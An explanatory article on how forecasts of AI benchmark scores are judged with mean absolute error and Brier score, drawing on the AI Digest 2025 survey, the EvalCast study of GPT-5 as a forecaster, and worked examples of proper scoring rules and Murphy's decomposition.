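# Mean absolute error and Brier score for forecasts of AI benchmark results

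## What is forecast when someone forecasts an AI benchmark result?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers and outside testers give to AI models to measure and compare them. Forecasting a benchmark result means stating, before the result is out, what a model will score. Survey respondents, prediction-market traders, professional forecasters and now language models make such forecasts. A forecast can be a percentage score or the probability of a yes/no event, such as a score passing 50%. Percentage forecasts are usually judged by mean absolute error and probability forecasts by Brier score, and lower is better on both. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between forecast and result. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

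The predictor is the person, crowd, statistical model or language model that makes the forecast. The target model is the AI model whose benchmark result is being forecast. A language model can be either. In an experiment in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 was the predictor and the older GPT-4 and GPT-4o were the target models.

### From right and wrong answers to a percentage

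Each task or question in a benchmark is called an item. SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, has 500 items, each a real problem report from a public Python project. The model solves an item if the change it writes to the code passes unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. Accuracy is the share of items solved. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard ranks Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0%, or 485 of the 500 items.

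Scores on a benchmark with few tasks move in large steps. Cybench consists of 40 hacking challenges from professional competitions. The best score in 2025 was 82%, by Claude Opus 4.5. The researcher Ajeya Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that this meant 32 challenges out of 39, since Anthropic had rebuilt only 39 of the 40. One more success would have raised the score by 2.6 percentage points. A percentage point is the unit of difference between two percentages, so 60% is 10 points above 50%.

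A run is one pass of a model through the items. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second run over the same items can produce a different score. One example is FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. A correct final answer earns one point and anything else earns none, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The research group ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times for *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. A single run solved 29% of the problems, but GPT-5 solved 46% of them at least once in the 32 runs. For at least 17% of the problems, GPT-5 therefore succeeded on some runs and failed on others. A forecaster can give only a probability that GPT-5 will solve such a problem on a given run.

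Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its task and carries out its commands. Vals AI lists GPT 5.5 at 82.6% on SWE-bench Verified with a minimal harness, 76.4% with OpenAI's Codex and 76.2% with a product from the company Factory. The predictor is forecasting a number that somebody will publish under particular conditions, so a forecast question has to specify the harness, the number of attempts per item, the date and whose report will count.

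### Mean, median and expected value

Suppose five people forecast a model's accuracy as 50, 55, 60, 65 and 95. The mean is the sum divided by the count, or 325 / 5 = 65. The median is the middle value when the forecasts are in order, which is 60. If the highest forecast had been 75 instead of 95, the mean would have dropped to 61 and the median would have stayed at 60.

The expected value is a mean that weights each possible result by its probability. Let one predictor believe that those same five scores have probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. The expected value is

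0.1 × 50 + 0.2 × 55 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.2 × 65 + 0.1 × 95 = 62.5.

The median of this belief is still 60, since a lower score and a higher score each have a probability of only 30%.

A yes/no event also has an expected value. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, an event with a probability of 70% has an expected value of 0.7, although the outcome can only be 0 or 1. Adding the expected values of a benchmark's items gives the expected number solved, even when success on one item makes success on another more likely. For example, a model that has probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of solving three items is expected to solve 1.5 of them, an expected accuracy of 50%.

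### Four kinds of forecast

The simplest kind is a point forecast, a single number with no statement of uncertainty, such as "this model will score 60%." Park and colleagues drew 2,290 questions of this kind from 1,519 research papers. For each one, the predictor reads a description of the task and test conditions, with the benchmark's name and all results removed, and predicts a score between 0 and 100.

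A yes/no forecast attaches a probability to an event. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gave 85% to the event that a frontier AI system would pass 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. This happened, and on September 1 Vals AI's leaderboard had ten models above 90%. The event can also be that one method beats another. Wen and colleagues (2025) studied forecasts of which of two research ideas would do better on existing benchmarks. A yes/no outcome doesn't record how far a score is from the threshold, so Khoja's event would have come out the same way at 90.2% as at 97%.

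An item forecast gives the probability that a particular model solves a particular item. The Stanford AIMS Lab presents Cybench results as a grid of eight models by 40 items, and an item forecast predicts one cell of such a grid before the result is known. A forecaster might give a model a 2% or 3% chance of solving "SOP", a reverse-engineering puzzle on which GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3 Opus all scored zero.

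A full distribution spreads probability over every possible score. Traders did this in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a prediction market on an index that combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. At one point they put 28% on a result below 170, 28% on 170 to 175, and 45% on 175 or more (the figures are rounded). Readers can derive the other forms of forecast from this distribution. For example, the median lies between 170 and 175, and the yes/no event "at least 175" has a probability of 45%. They couldn't derive the distribution from a single number such as 172, because a forecaster could give that number while nearly certain or very unsure. Many forecasters give only an interval, such as a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing the result.

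### The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025

One survey collected both percentage forecasts and yes/no forecasts from the same people. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, created it with researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), the form was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, every question was optional, and 421 respondents remained after the data was filtered. The organizers recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. In Epoch AI's analysis, 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience with AI, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. The respondents were young and technically minded, with high expectations for AI, so their median forecasts may differ considerably from what AI experts in general thought.

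Five questions concerned benchmarks. A typical one read "What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025?"

| Benchmark | Items | Record given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 500 | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 40 | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 369 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
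| FrontierMath (mathematics) | several hundred | 2.0%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 7 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster. METR, the evaluation group that built it, scores each problem on a scale where the starting code gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. A model that beats the reference scores above 1, so the result is not a percentage. On the other four benchmarks, the median forecast was 7.1 percentage points too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low by 20 points for Cybench, 12.6 for OSWorld and 0.7 for FrontierMath. The mean absolute error across these four was 10.1 points.

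The questions asked for the best published score by any model, so respondents had to predict what companies would choose to publish as well as what their models could do. This seems to have made their Cybench forecasts less accurate. Epoch AI read the few dozen written rationales and found that many argued companies would rather not advertise a high hacking score. The organizers may have added to the error by telling respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

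The pooled median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath looks very accurate, but it deserves some suspicion because it partly reflects the mix of forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced its model o3. The announcement came about three weeks into the survey and raised the record from 2% to 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was below 24%, and the median from after it was above the final result. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 after.

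Outcomes can change too. The organizers first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the error of the median forecast from 6.3 points to 12.6. OSWorld's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the result came from a somewhat different test than the one respondents had forecast. The RE-Bench outcome is based on five of the seven problems.

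Respondents could add 80% intervals, and a minority did. For SWE-bench Verified 87.0% of 146 intervals contained the outcome, for Cybench 70.0% of 130.

Four yes/no questions were about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company rated the danger from its models in four areas as low, medium, high or critical. Respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise by the end of 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy (both from low to medium), and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and 40% for persuasion (both from medium to high). OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025, so that question has no outcome. The final results count the other three as yes, which gives the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues still expected to leave the weapons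 question unresolved because OpenAI had changed how it tracked that risk. Since all three outcomes were yes, someone who answered 100% to every question would get a perfect score, so the results can't be used to distinguish good judgment from a habit of overestimating risk.

### Where the benchmarks stand now

The outcomes in the table date from the end of 2025, and models have since come close to the maximum score on several of these tests. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, saying that some of its tests were flawed and that items had leaked into training data (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Vals AI has archived it as saturated, meaning that the top scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish models. Anthropic reports a perfect score on Cybench for Claude Mythos Preview. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath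 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, an extra-hard set that did not exist when the survey ran, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The OSWorld 2.0 score matches the 2025 OSWorld outcome only by coincidence, because it includes partial credit and covers only tasks that work offline.

A percentage score close to its maximum leaves little to forecast. The successor survey, which closed on January 25, 2026, includes measures without a maximum, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index and the doubling time of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes half of the time. Respondents forecast its doubling time in months. Traders in a matching Manifold market, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, had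 a median forecast between 3.5 and 4 months.

### Who else forecasts, and why

Many people want forecasts as early warning. The organizers of the AI Digest survey chose benchmarks that bear on whether AI can automate AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute puts similar questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked all three groups to forecast the longest time horizon by the end of 2026 at a stricter 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The institute notes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that earlier panels of experts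 and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Cotra also underestimated progress with a January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour horizon at 50% success, and about a month later called the software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

Researchers have the more practical motive of saving money. Building a benchmark is expensive, and Park and colleagues want to know beforehand whether a planned one will be too easy or too hard to be useful. Training runs take even more time. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to predict a machine-learning program's new score under each of 288 changes, all suggested by language models. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of the score change for 82% of the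 ideas, and Kimi K3, the weakest of the five, for 69%. The researchers consider that good enough to decide which experiments to run first, but not to replace running them.

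## What does mean absolute error measure, and what does it reward?

If a predictor's forecasts on n questions are x₁ to xₙ and the results are y₁ to yₙ, the formula for mean absolute error (MAE) is

MAE = (|x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|) / n.

The vertical bars drop the sign of each gap, so a forecast 5 points too high and a forecast 5 points too low both count as 5. Perfect forecasts give an MAE of 0. MAE has the same units as the results, so on a benchmark scored in percentages, an MAE of 10 means an average miss of 10 percentage points.

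### The survey's four percentage questions

For the AI Digest survey's median forecasts on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath, the mean absolute error is (7.1 + 20 + 12.6 + 0.7) / 4 = 10.1 points. Including RE-Bench's error of 0.03 would lower the average to 8.1, but that number would be meaningless because the RE-Bench error is on a different scale.

An MAE depends on the recorded results as much as on the forecasts. When the organizers corrected the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, the MAE rose from 8.5 (34.1 / 4) to 10.1, although no forecast had changed. When one error changes, the MAE changes by that amount divided by the number of questions, here 6.3 / 4, or about 1.6 points. With 100 questions, the same correction would have raised the MAE by 0.06 points.

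For FrontierMath, respondents saw a record of 24%, which came from OpenAI's tests of o3. The outcome came from Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was about 18.7%, so anyone who extrapolated from the record started about 5 points too high.

The 10.1-point error is also for a pooled forecast, and individual respondents could miss by much more. According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast made before the o3 announcement was around 30 points too low, and the median made after it was around 10 points too high. So at least half of the early respondents missed by roughly 30 points or more, and at least half of the later ones by roughly 10 or more.

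### What one large miss does to a short list

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd estimated that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, an absolute error of 62 points. The error can still grow before the year ends, but it can't shrink, because the best score can't fall. Most forecasters had expected even less progress than Todd. Part of the gap may come from the corrected version of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released after the forecast.

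Suppose one predictor had made the survey's four median forecasts and this one. The errors would total 102.4 points, and the MAE would be 20.5 instead of the 10.1 for the four survey forecasts alone. This forecast would account for 61% of the total error. In a list of 101 questions where the other 100 had an average error of 10.1, the same miss would raise the MAE only to 10.6.

Squaring the errors before averaging them would make the problem worse, because the FrontierMath miss would then account for 86% of the total. The median error is much steadier, at 9.85 for the survey's four questions and 12.6 with the fifth added. A reader can't tell from only an MAE over a handful of questions whether the predictor was moderately wrong throughout or badly wrong once, so it helps to see the individual errors.

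Large misses can also share a cause. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd explains the misses on both questions the same way. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow back down, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two trends. Whether a halfway forecast is sensible depends on which score is used.

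### Why absolute error rewards the median

Suppose the highest score so far on a benchmark is 40%. A predictor believes there is a 60% chance that no developer will publish a better score before the deadline, and a 40% chance that a new model will score 80%. The predictor has to forecast the top score at the deadline with one number.

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
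|---|---|---|
| 40 (the median) | 16 | 640 |
| 56 (the mean) | 19.2 | 384 |
| 60 (halfway) | 20 | 400 |
| 80 | 24 | 960 |

If a benchmark score has a 60% chance of being 40 and a 40% chance of being 80, a forecast of 40 has an expected absolute error of 0.4 × 40 = 16. A forecast of 56 misses by 16 or by 24, so its expected absolute error is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 24 = 19.2. Squared error favors the forecast of 56 instead, because squaring gives the 40-point miss much more weight. The expected squared error is 0.4 × 1,600 = 640 for a forecast of 40 and 0.6 × 256 + 0.4 × 576 = 384 for a forecast of 56.

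The same reasoning works for any belief. Raising a forecast by one point increases the error by one point if the result is at or below the old forecast, and reduces it by one point if the result is at or above the new one. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, and lowering the forecast does so as long as more than half lies below. The expected error is therefore lowest at the median. In the example, each point above 40 adds 0.6 to the expected error and subtracts 0.4, a net increase of 0.2, so moving the forecast up 16 points raises the expected error from 16 to 19.2.

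The size of the possible jump doesn't change the best forecast. If the new model might get 100% instead of 80%, the best forecast is still 40. That is awkward for anyone who wants forecasts as early warning, because a predictor who sees a 40% chance of a large jump gets the best expected score by forecasting no jump. The best forecast can also change abruptly. At even odds, every number from 40 to 80 has the same expected absolute error of 20 points, but if the new model becomes slightly more likely than not, the best forecast is 80. A forecast halfway between two equally likely trends therefore has the same expected error as a forecast of either one, even though it is certain to be wrong.

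A score can rank forecasters misleadingly when it rewards a different kind of number from the one they report. Gneiting (2009) demonstrates this in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* with simulated forecasts of the daily value of a volatile asset. One forecaster, the statistician, knows the process that generates the values and always reports the true mean for the next day. The optimist forecasts 5 every day, and the pessimist forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist scored best, with an MAE of 0.96, compared with 0.97 for the statistician and 4.35 for the optimist.

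The pessimist won because many of the values were small and a few were very large. The median for a given day was 0.455 times the mean, so the statistician's forecasts were more than twice the median, which minimizes expected absolute error. Under squared error the statistician won, scoring 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61. Gneiting then added a forecaster who knew what the statistician knew but reported the median, and this forecaster had the lowest MAE of the four, 0.86.

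Gneiting therefore recommends either telling forecasters in advance which score will be used, or asking them for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the median, and using a score that fits it. Benchmark forecasting does not always follow this rule. Park and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-5 for a "point estimate" from 0 to 100 without mentioning MAE or the median. The harm is probably small for scores in the middle of the scale, where a predictor's belief may be roughly symmetric and the mean and median nearly equal. It is likely to be larger near the ends. If a predictor expects a model to score 3%, the model can score at most 3 points lower but up to 97 points higher, which tends to pull the mean above the median.

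### Direction, confidence and place on the scale

MAE doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. The survey's MAE is 10.1, and its four errors, calculated as forecast minus result, are +7.1, −20, −12.6 and −0.7. These average −6.55, so the median forecasts were too low overall. The direction of the errors matters when correcting a predictor. A predictor who is always 10 points too low has an MAE of 10 and could reach zero by adding 10 to every forecast. No such correction would help a predictor who misses by 10 points in either direction at random, though the MAE is the same. The survey respondents were closer to the second case, because even with hindsight, adding 6.55 points to all four medians would have lowered the MAE only to 9.75.

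Absolute error also doesn't measure confidence. If two forecasts have a median of 60, they get the same absolute error whatever the result, even if one is nearly certain of a score between 58 and 62 and the other treats anything from 30 to 90 as plausible. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls absolute error proper but not strictly proper. No forecast has a lower expected error than the true distribution, but every other distribution with the right median does equally well.

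Mean absolute error leaves out information such as the survey's optional 80% intervals, which show how sure respondents were. On FrontierMath, the median forecast missed by 0.7 points, yet only 76.5% of the 132 intervals contained the outcome. On SWE-bench Verified, the median missed by ten times as much, but 87.0% of the intervals contained the outcome. Many FrontierMath respondents were too sure of wrong forecasts, which the accuracy of the pooled median doesn't show.

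Finally, mean absolute error weights a point the same everywhere on the scale. Todd regrets overlooking that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Missing the first step adds 2 points to a predictor's total error, while missing the second adds 10. Similarly, near the top of the scale, an improvement from 94% to 97% halves the number of failures but raises the score by only 3 points.

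Dividing each error by the result creates a strong incentive to forecast too low. A forecast of zero is always off by 100% of the result, while a forecast that is too high can be off by thousands of percent. In Gneiting's simulation, the pessimist's average percentage error was about one eighteenth of the statistician's.

### EvalCast: forecasts from a description alone

Four survey questions are too few to establish how good a predictor is. Park and colleagues drew a much larger set of 2,290 questions from research papers and named it EvalCast (Precog in earlier versions). In each question, or record, the predictor estimates a published score of GPT-4 or GPT-4o. With only two target models, the differences between scores come mostly from the tasks and test conditions.

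The researchers took results from tables in published papers. For each result, they gave GPT-5-mini the paper that reported the score and, if different, the paper that introduced the dataset. GPT-5-mini then wrote an anonymous description for the predictor, covering the task, the origin of the data, the scoring method, the likely sources of difficulty and the instructions given to the target model. Human reviewers checked 30 descriptions and found none that revealed a name or a score.

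The set includes seven performance measures, all with a natural range from 0 to 100. Accuracy is the most common. Others, such as BLEU and ROUGE, measure how closely a generated text overlaps with a reference text. Where a paper reported a fraction, the researchers multiplied it by 100, so 0.35 became 35.

One of their illustrations uses word puzzles from a radio show. Listeners solve some puzzles live within seconds and have a week for others. From a description of each kind, the system predicted that GPT-4o would solve 68% of the live puzzles and 14% of the weekly ones. The actual scores were 65% and 6%, so the errors were 3 and 8 points and the MAE was 5.5. Across the whole set the forecasts were much less accurate:

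| Predictor | MAE, 767 records from 2023–2024 | MAE, 1,523 records from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test-set average | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Average of the most similar records | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.4 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 22.9 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.6 |

The test-set average baseline forecasts the mean of all the results for every record. No real predictor could use it, because it requires knowing the answers. The median is the constant forecast that minimizes mean absolute error, so forecasting the median result every time would have matched or improved on the baseline's errors of 21.4 and 23.0. GPT-5's error was 6.7 points lower than the baseline's on the older records and 8.4 points lower on the newer ones. The open-weight Qwen models' errors were within a few points of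 the baseline's, and sometimes higher.

GPT-5 might have remembered some of the older results from its training data. The 2025 results guard against this because they come from papers published after the predictors' training data ended. GPT-5's error was nearly the same on the older and 2025 results, which is good evidence that memory explains little of its performance. Its accuracy was also nearly the same on new datasets as on established ones, where a predictor might know earlier results on the same test. Mathematics and instruction-following were harder to forecast than multilingual tasks, and GPT-4o's scores were harder to forecast than GPT-4's.

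The MAE of about 15 also averages over different measures. GPT-5's errors were larger on precision and recall, and smaller on BLEU and ROUGE. The smaller errors are less impressive than they look, because BLEU and ROUGE scores vary little, and language models sometimes predicted them less accurately than if they had always guessed the measure's average.

For a comparison with people, Park and colleagues asked six graduate students and one professor, all specialists in language processing and machine learning, to forecast 20 accuracy scores each. They had the same descriptions, two to three minutes per question and no access to outside sources. Their MAE over the 140 questions was 19.6, compared with 21.7 for predicting the average of those results every time and 13.6 for GPT-5. An earlier version of the paper reports 12.3 for GPT-5 with a search tool. The pilot was small and the forecasters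 were hurried and unpracticed, so it is weak evidence about how well experts could do with time and access to the literature. The researchers acknowledge that training might have improved the forecasters' results.

GPT-5 also labeled its confidence in each forecast with one of ten phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The researchers recalculated the MAE using only forecasts at or above a confidence threshold, which they raised step by step. The error generally fell as the threshold rose, reaching 9.9 at high confidence. GPT-5's stated confidence therefore gives some indication of which forecasts are more accurate, but the MAE for the full set doesn't take it into account. An MAE at high confidence isn't comparable with one for all questions, because any predictor can lower its average error by skipping the questions it finds hard, and the remaining questions may be easy for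 every predictor.

In the last test, the researchers collected 79 results from 52 papers published between September 5 and September 23, 2025. GPT-5 made its forecasts before search engines had indexed the papers, so it could use web search with little risk of finding the answers. Its MAE was 14.0, compared with 25.5 for using the average of the results as every forecast. The 23 forecasts with more than 50% confidence had an average error of 9.3, and the other 56 had an average error of about 15.9. Before their paper was public, the researchers also had GPT-5 predict its own MAE in the study. It predicted 16.0, and the actual MAE was 14.7.

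## What does the Brier score measure, and what does it reward?

If a predictor gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to n events, and the outcomes y₁ to yₙ count as 1 for yes and 0 for no, the formula is

Brier score = ((p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²) / n.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950 for weather forecasts. A forecast of 100% scores 0 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so anyone with an average score above 0.25 would have done better by saying 50% every time. Khoja's 85% forecast for SWE-bench Verified came true and scored 0.15² = 0.0225. If it hadn't, it would have scored 0.85² = 0.7225, about 32 times as much.

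Brier's original formula also covers events with more than two possible results. It adds up the squared gaps for all the categories, so it runs from 0 to 2. For a yes/no event, the gap for "no" is as large as the gap for "yes", so the original formula gives twice the usual score. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 on the usual scale and 0.5 on the original one, so a score of 0.3 is worse than always saying 50% on the usual scale but better on the original. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, divides the original sum by the number of categories, which gives the usual score for yes/no events. Comparing scores from different papers therefore requires knowing which version each one uses.

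### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose an event has probability q and the predictor states p. The score is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The predictor controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The second term remains even if the predictor states the true probability. If q is instead the predictor's own belief, the same algebra shows that reporting q gives the best expected score under that belief. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is strictly proper because every other forecast has a worse expected score.

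For example, a predictor who believes that a model has a 70% chance of passing a threshold expects a Brier score of 0.21 if they forecast 70%. Exaggerating to 90% or hedging to 50% worsens the expected score to 0.25. Under absolute error, exaggerating to 90% would improve the expected score.

Small misstatements of the probability add little to the expected Brier score. A forecast that is 10 percentage points off adds 0.01, and one that is 30 points off adds 0.09. The direction of the error makes no difference, which can lead to rankings that many people would dispute. Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, discusses an event with a 10% probability. A forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.1, while a forecast of 25% has a worse one, 0.1125, even though the 0% forecast rules the event out.

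This could matter when forecasts serve as early warnings, since missing a dangerous capability may do much more harm than a false alarm. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, penalizes a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A 0% forecast of something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. When two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the Brier score treats them as equal, but Machete proves that the logarithmic score favors the less confident one.

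### The AI Digest survey's score

The survey's median respondent gave 60%, 30% and 65% to OpenAI raising its risk ratings for cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. All three outcomes were yes, so the Brier score is

(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 = (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) / 3 = 0.2575.

This is slightly worse than always saying 50%, even though two of the three forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says the median forecaster got those two right. Those forecasts earn only modest scores because they were cautious, at 60% and 65%, and the weapons question accounts for 63% of the total error. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much models could help people without expertise to create such weapons.

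That one question could easily have turned out differently. The median forecasts would have scored 0.14 if the organizers had left it unresolved, as they once expected to, and 0.12 if they had resolved it as no.

Three questions are also too few to distinguish a bad predictor from an unlucky one. If 60%, 30% and 65% had been the true probabilities and the three events had been independent, these forecasts would still have scored worse than 0.25 about 40% of the time. The real events probably weren't independent, since all depended on the progress of one company's models and on how that company rated them. The survey's score is therefore no evidence that its respondents were worse than a coin flip, and a score of 0.14 would have been little evidence that they were better.

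### Murphy's decomposition

With more questions, it becomes possible to ask why a score is good or bad. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

Calculating the terms requires sorting the forecasts into groups with the same stated probability. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall share of events that happened. It depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for every predictor who answers the same questions. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of events in that group that happened. Much of the literature calls this term "reliability", which is confusing because a lower value is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and b. It is high when the predictor has separated events that tend to happen from events that don't.

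Suppose a predictor answers 20 questions about whether models will pass certain thresholds. It gives ten of the events a probability of 80%, and seven of them happen. It gives the other ten a probability of 20%, and one happens. Overall, 8 of the 20 events (40%) happen.

- Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.
- Calibration error is the average of (0.8 − 0.7)² and (0.2 − 0.1)², which is 0.01.
- Resolution is the average of (0.7 − 0.4)² and (0.1 − 0.4)², which is 0.09.

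The Brier score is 0.24 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.16, the same as the average of the 20 squared errors.

The formula works because outcomes vary both between groups and within them. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) starts from an earlier split by Sanders, in which the score is the calibration error plus the average variance of the outcomes within each group. In the example, the variances are 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which average 0.15, and adding the calibration error of 0.01 gives a score of 0.16. The total variance of the outcomes is 0.24. Of this, 0.09 comes from differences between the groups, and the remaining 0.15 is variation within them that the forecasts didn't capture.

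Other predictors could have divided the same 20 questions into the same two groups but stated different probabilities:

| Forecasts for the two groups | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 70% and 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 40% and 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 20% and 80% | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* describes Stefan Siegert's interpretation of the terms, in which each term compares two scores.

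Calibration error is the predictor's score minus the score it would have had with corrected probabilities, here 0.16 − 0.15. Resolution is the score of a constant forecast at the overall share minus that corrected score, here 0.24 − 0.15. The 2023 paper calls this reading persuasive, and the split is useful in practice because a simple adjustment could remove the calibration error, while resolution reflects the predictor's information about individual questions.

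The constant forecast of 40% is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the questions apart. The reversed forecasts in the last row have the same resolution as the first two, because resolution ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a predictor who is certain and wrong every time has the highest possible resolution. That predictor's calibration error is 1, so its Brier score is also 1.

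Overconfidence in a few forecasts can outweigh the benefit of accurate forecasts elsewhere. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives an example in which events have true probabilities of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%, each equally common. The predictor states the true probability, except that it says 100% when the true probability is 55%. Its calibration error is 0.034 and its resolution is 0.029, so it scores slightly worse than a predictor that always says 30%. Saying 55% instead of 100% would improve its expected score from 0.215 to 0.181.

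These terms are hard to estimate from few forecasts, because chance makes the share in each group differ from the stated probability. When Siegert simulated 100 samples of 250 forecasts each, the usual estimates of calibration error and resolution were both about 10% too high on average. The problem is much worse with groups of ten. A perfectly calibrated predictor who says 80% on ten independent questions has an expected calibration error of 0.8 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.016. That is more than the 0.01 in the example above, so the predictor in that example may have been perfectly calibrated. The formula gives zero uncertainty, zero resolution and a calibration error of 0.2575 for the survey's three questions, because every outcome was yes and every forecast was in its own group. Analysts can get larger groups by combining similar forecasts, such as everything from 70% to 80%, but then the three terms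 no longer add up exactly to the score.

### Low scores, calibration and zero

A poorly calibrated predictor can have a low Brier score, although people often take a low score as proof of good calibration. Hoessly tested this with simulated medical forecasts. One predictor gave every person's true probability of being a smoker and had a median score of 0.168. Another overstated every person's probability of osteoporosis by 10 percentage points and scored 0.064. The miscalibrated predictor had the lower score because osteoporosis was rarer, affecting 7% of people, while 26% smoked. The same could happen with item forecasts on a very hard benchmark. If a predictor gives a model a 10% chance on each of 100 items and the model solves two, the Brier score is 0.026, which looks excellent even though the predictor expected five times as many successes.

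Even on the same questions, predictors with different faults can get equal scores. In another of Hoessly's simulations, one predictor's forecasts were always 10 percentage points too high, and another's were 10 points too high or too low at random. Both had a median score of 0.176, compared with 0.166 for perfect forecasts. Subtracting 10 points would correct the first predictor's forecasts. The second was already nearly calibrated, because its errors canceled out among forecasts with the same stated probability, and it could improve only by learning more about each case.

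The other common mistake is to expect a perfect predictor, meaning one who states the true probabilities, to score zero. A predictor who correctly says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. With true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, Hoessly's perfect predictor had a median score of 0.167, and in samples of 300 forecasts its score was usually between 0.144 and 0.190. A score of exactly zero requires forecasts of only 0% and 100%, all of them right. Hoessly considers such a score more likely to indicate an error than a perfect model. In benchmark forecasting, an obvious check would be whether the predictor had already seen the results.

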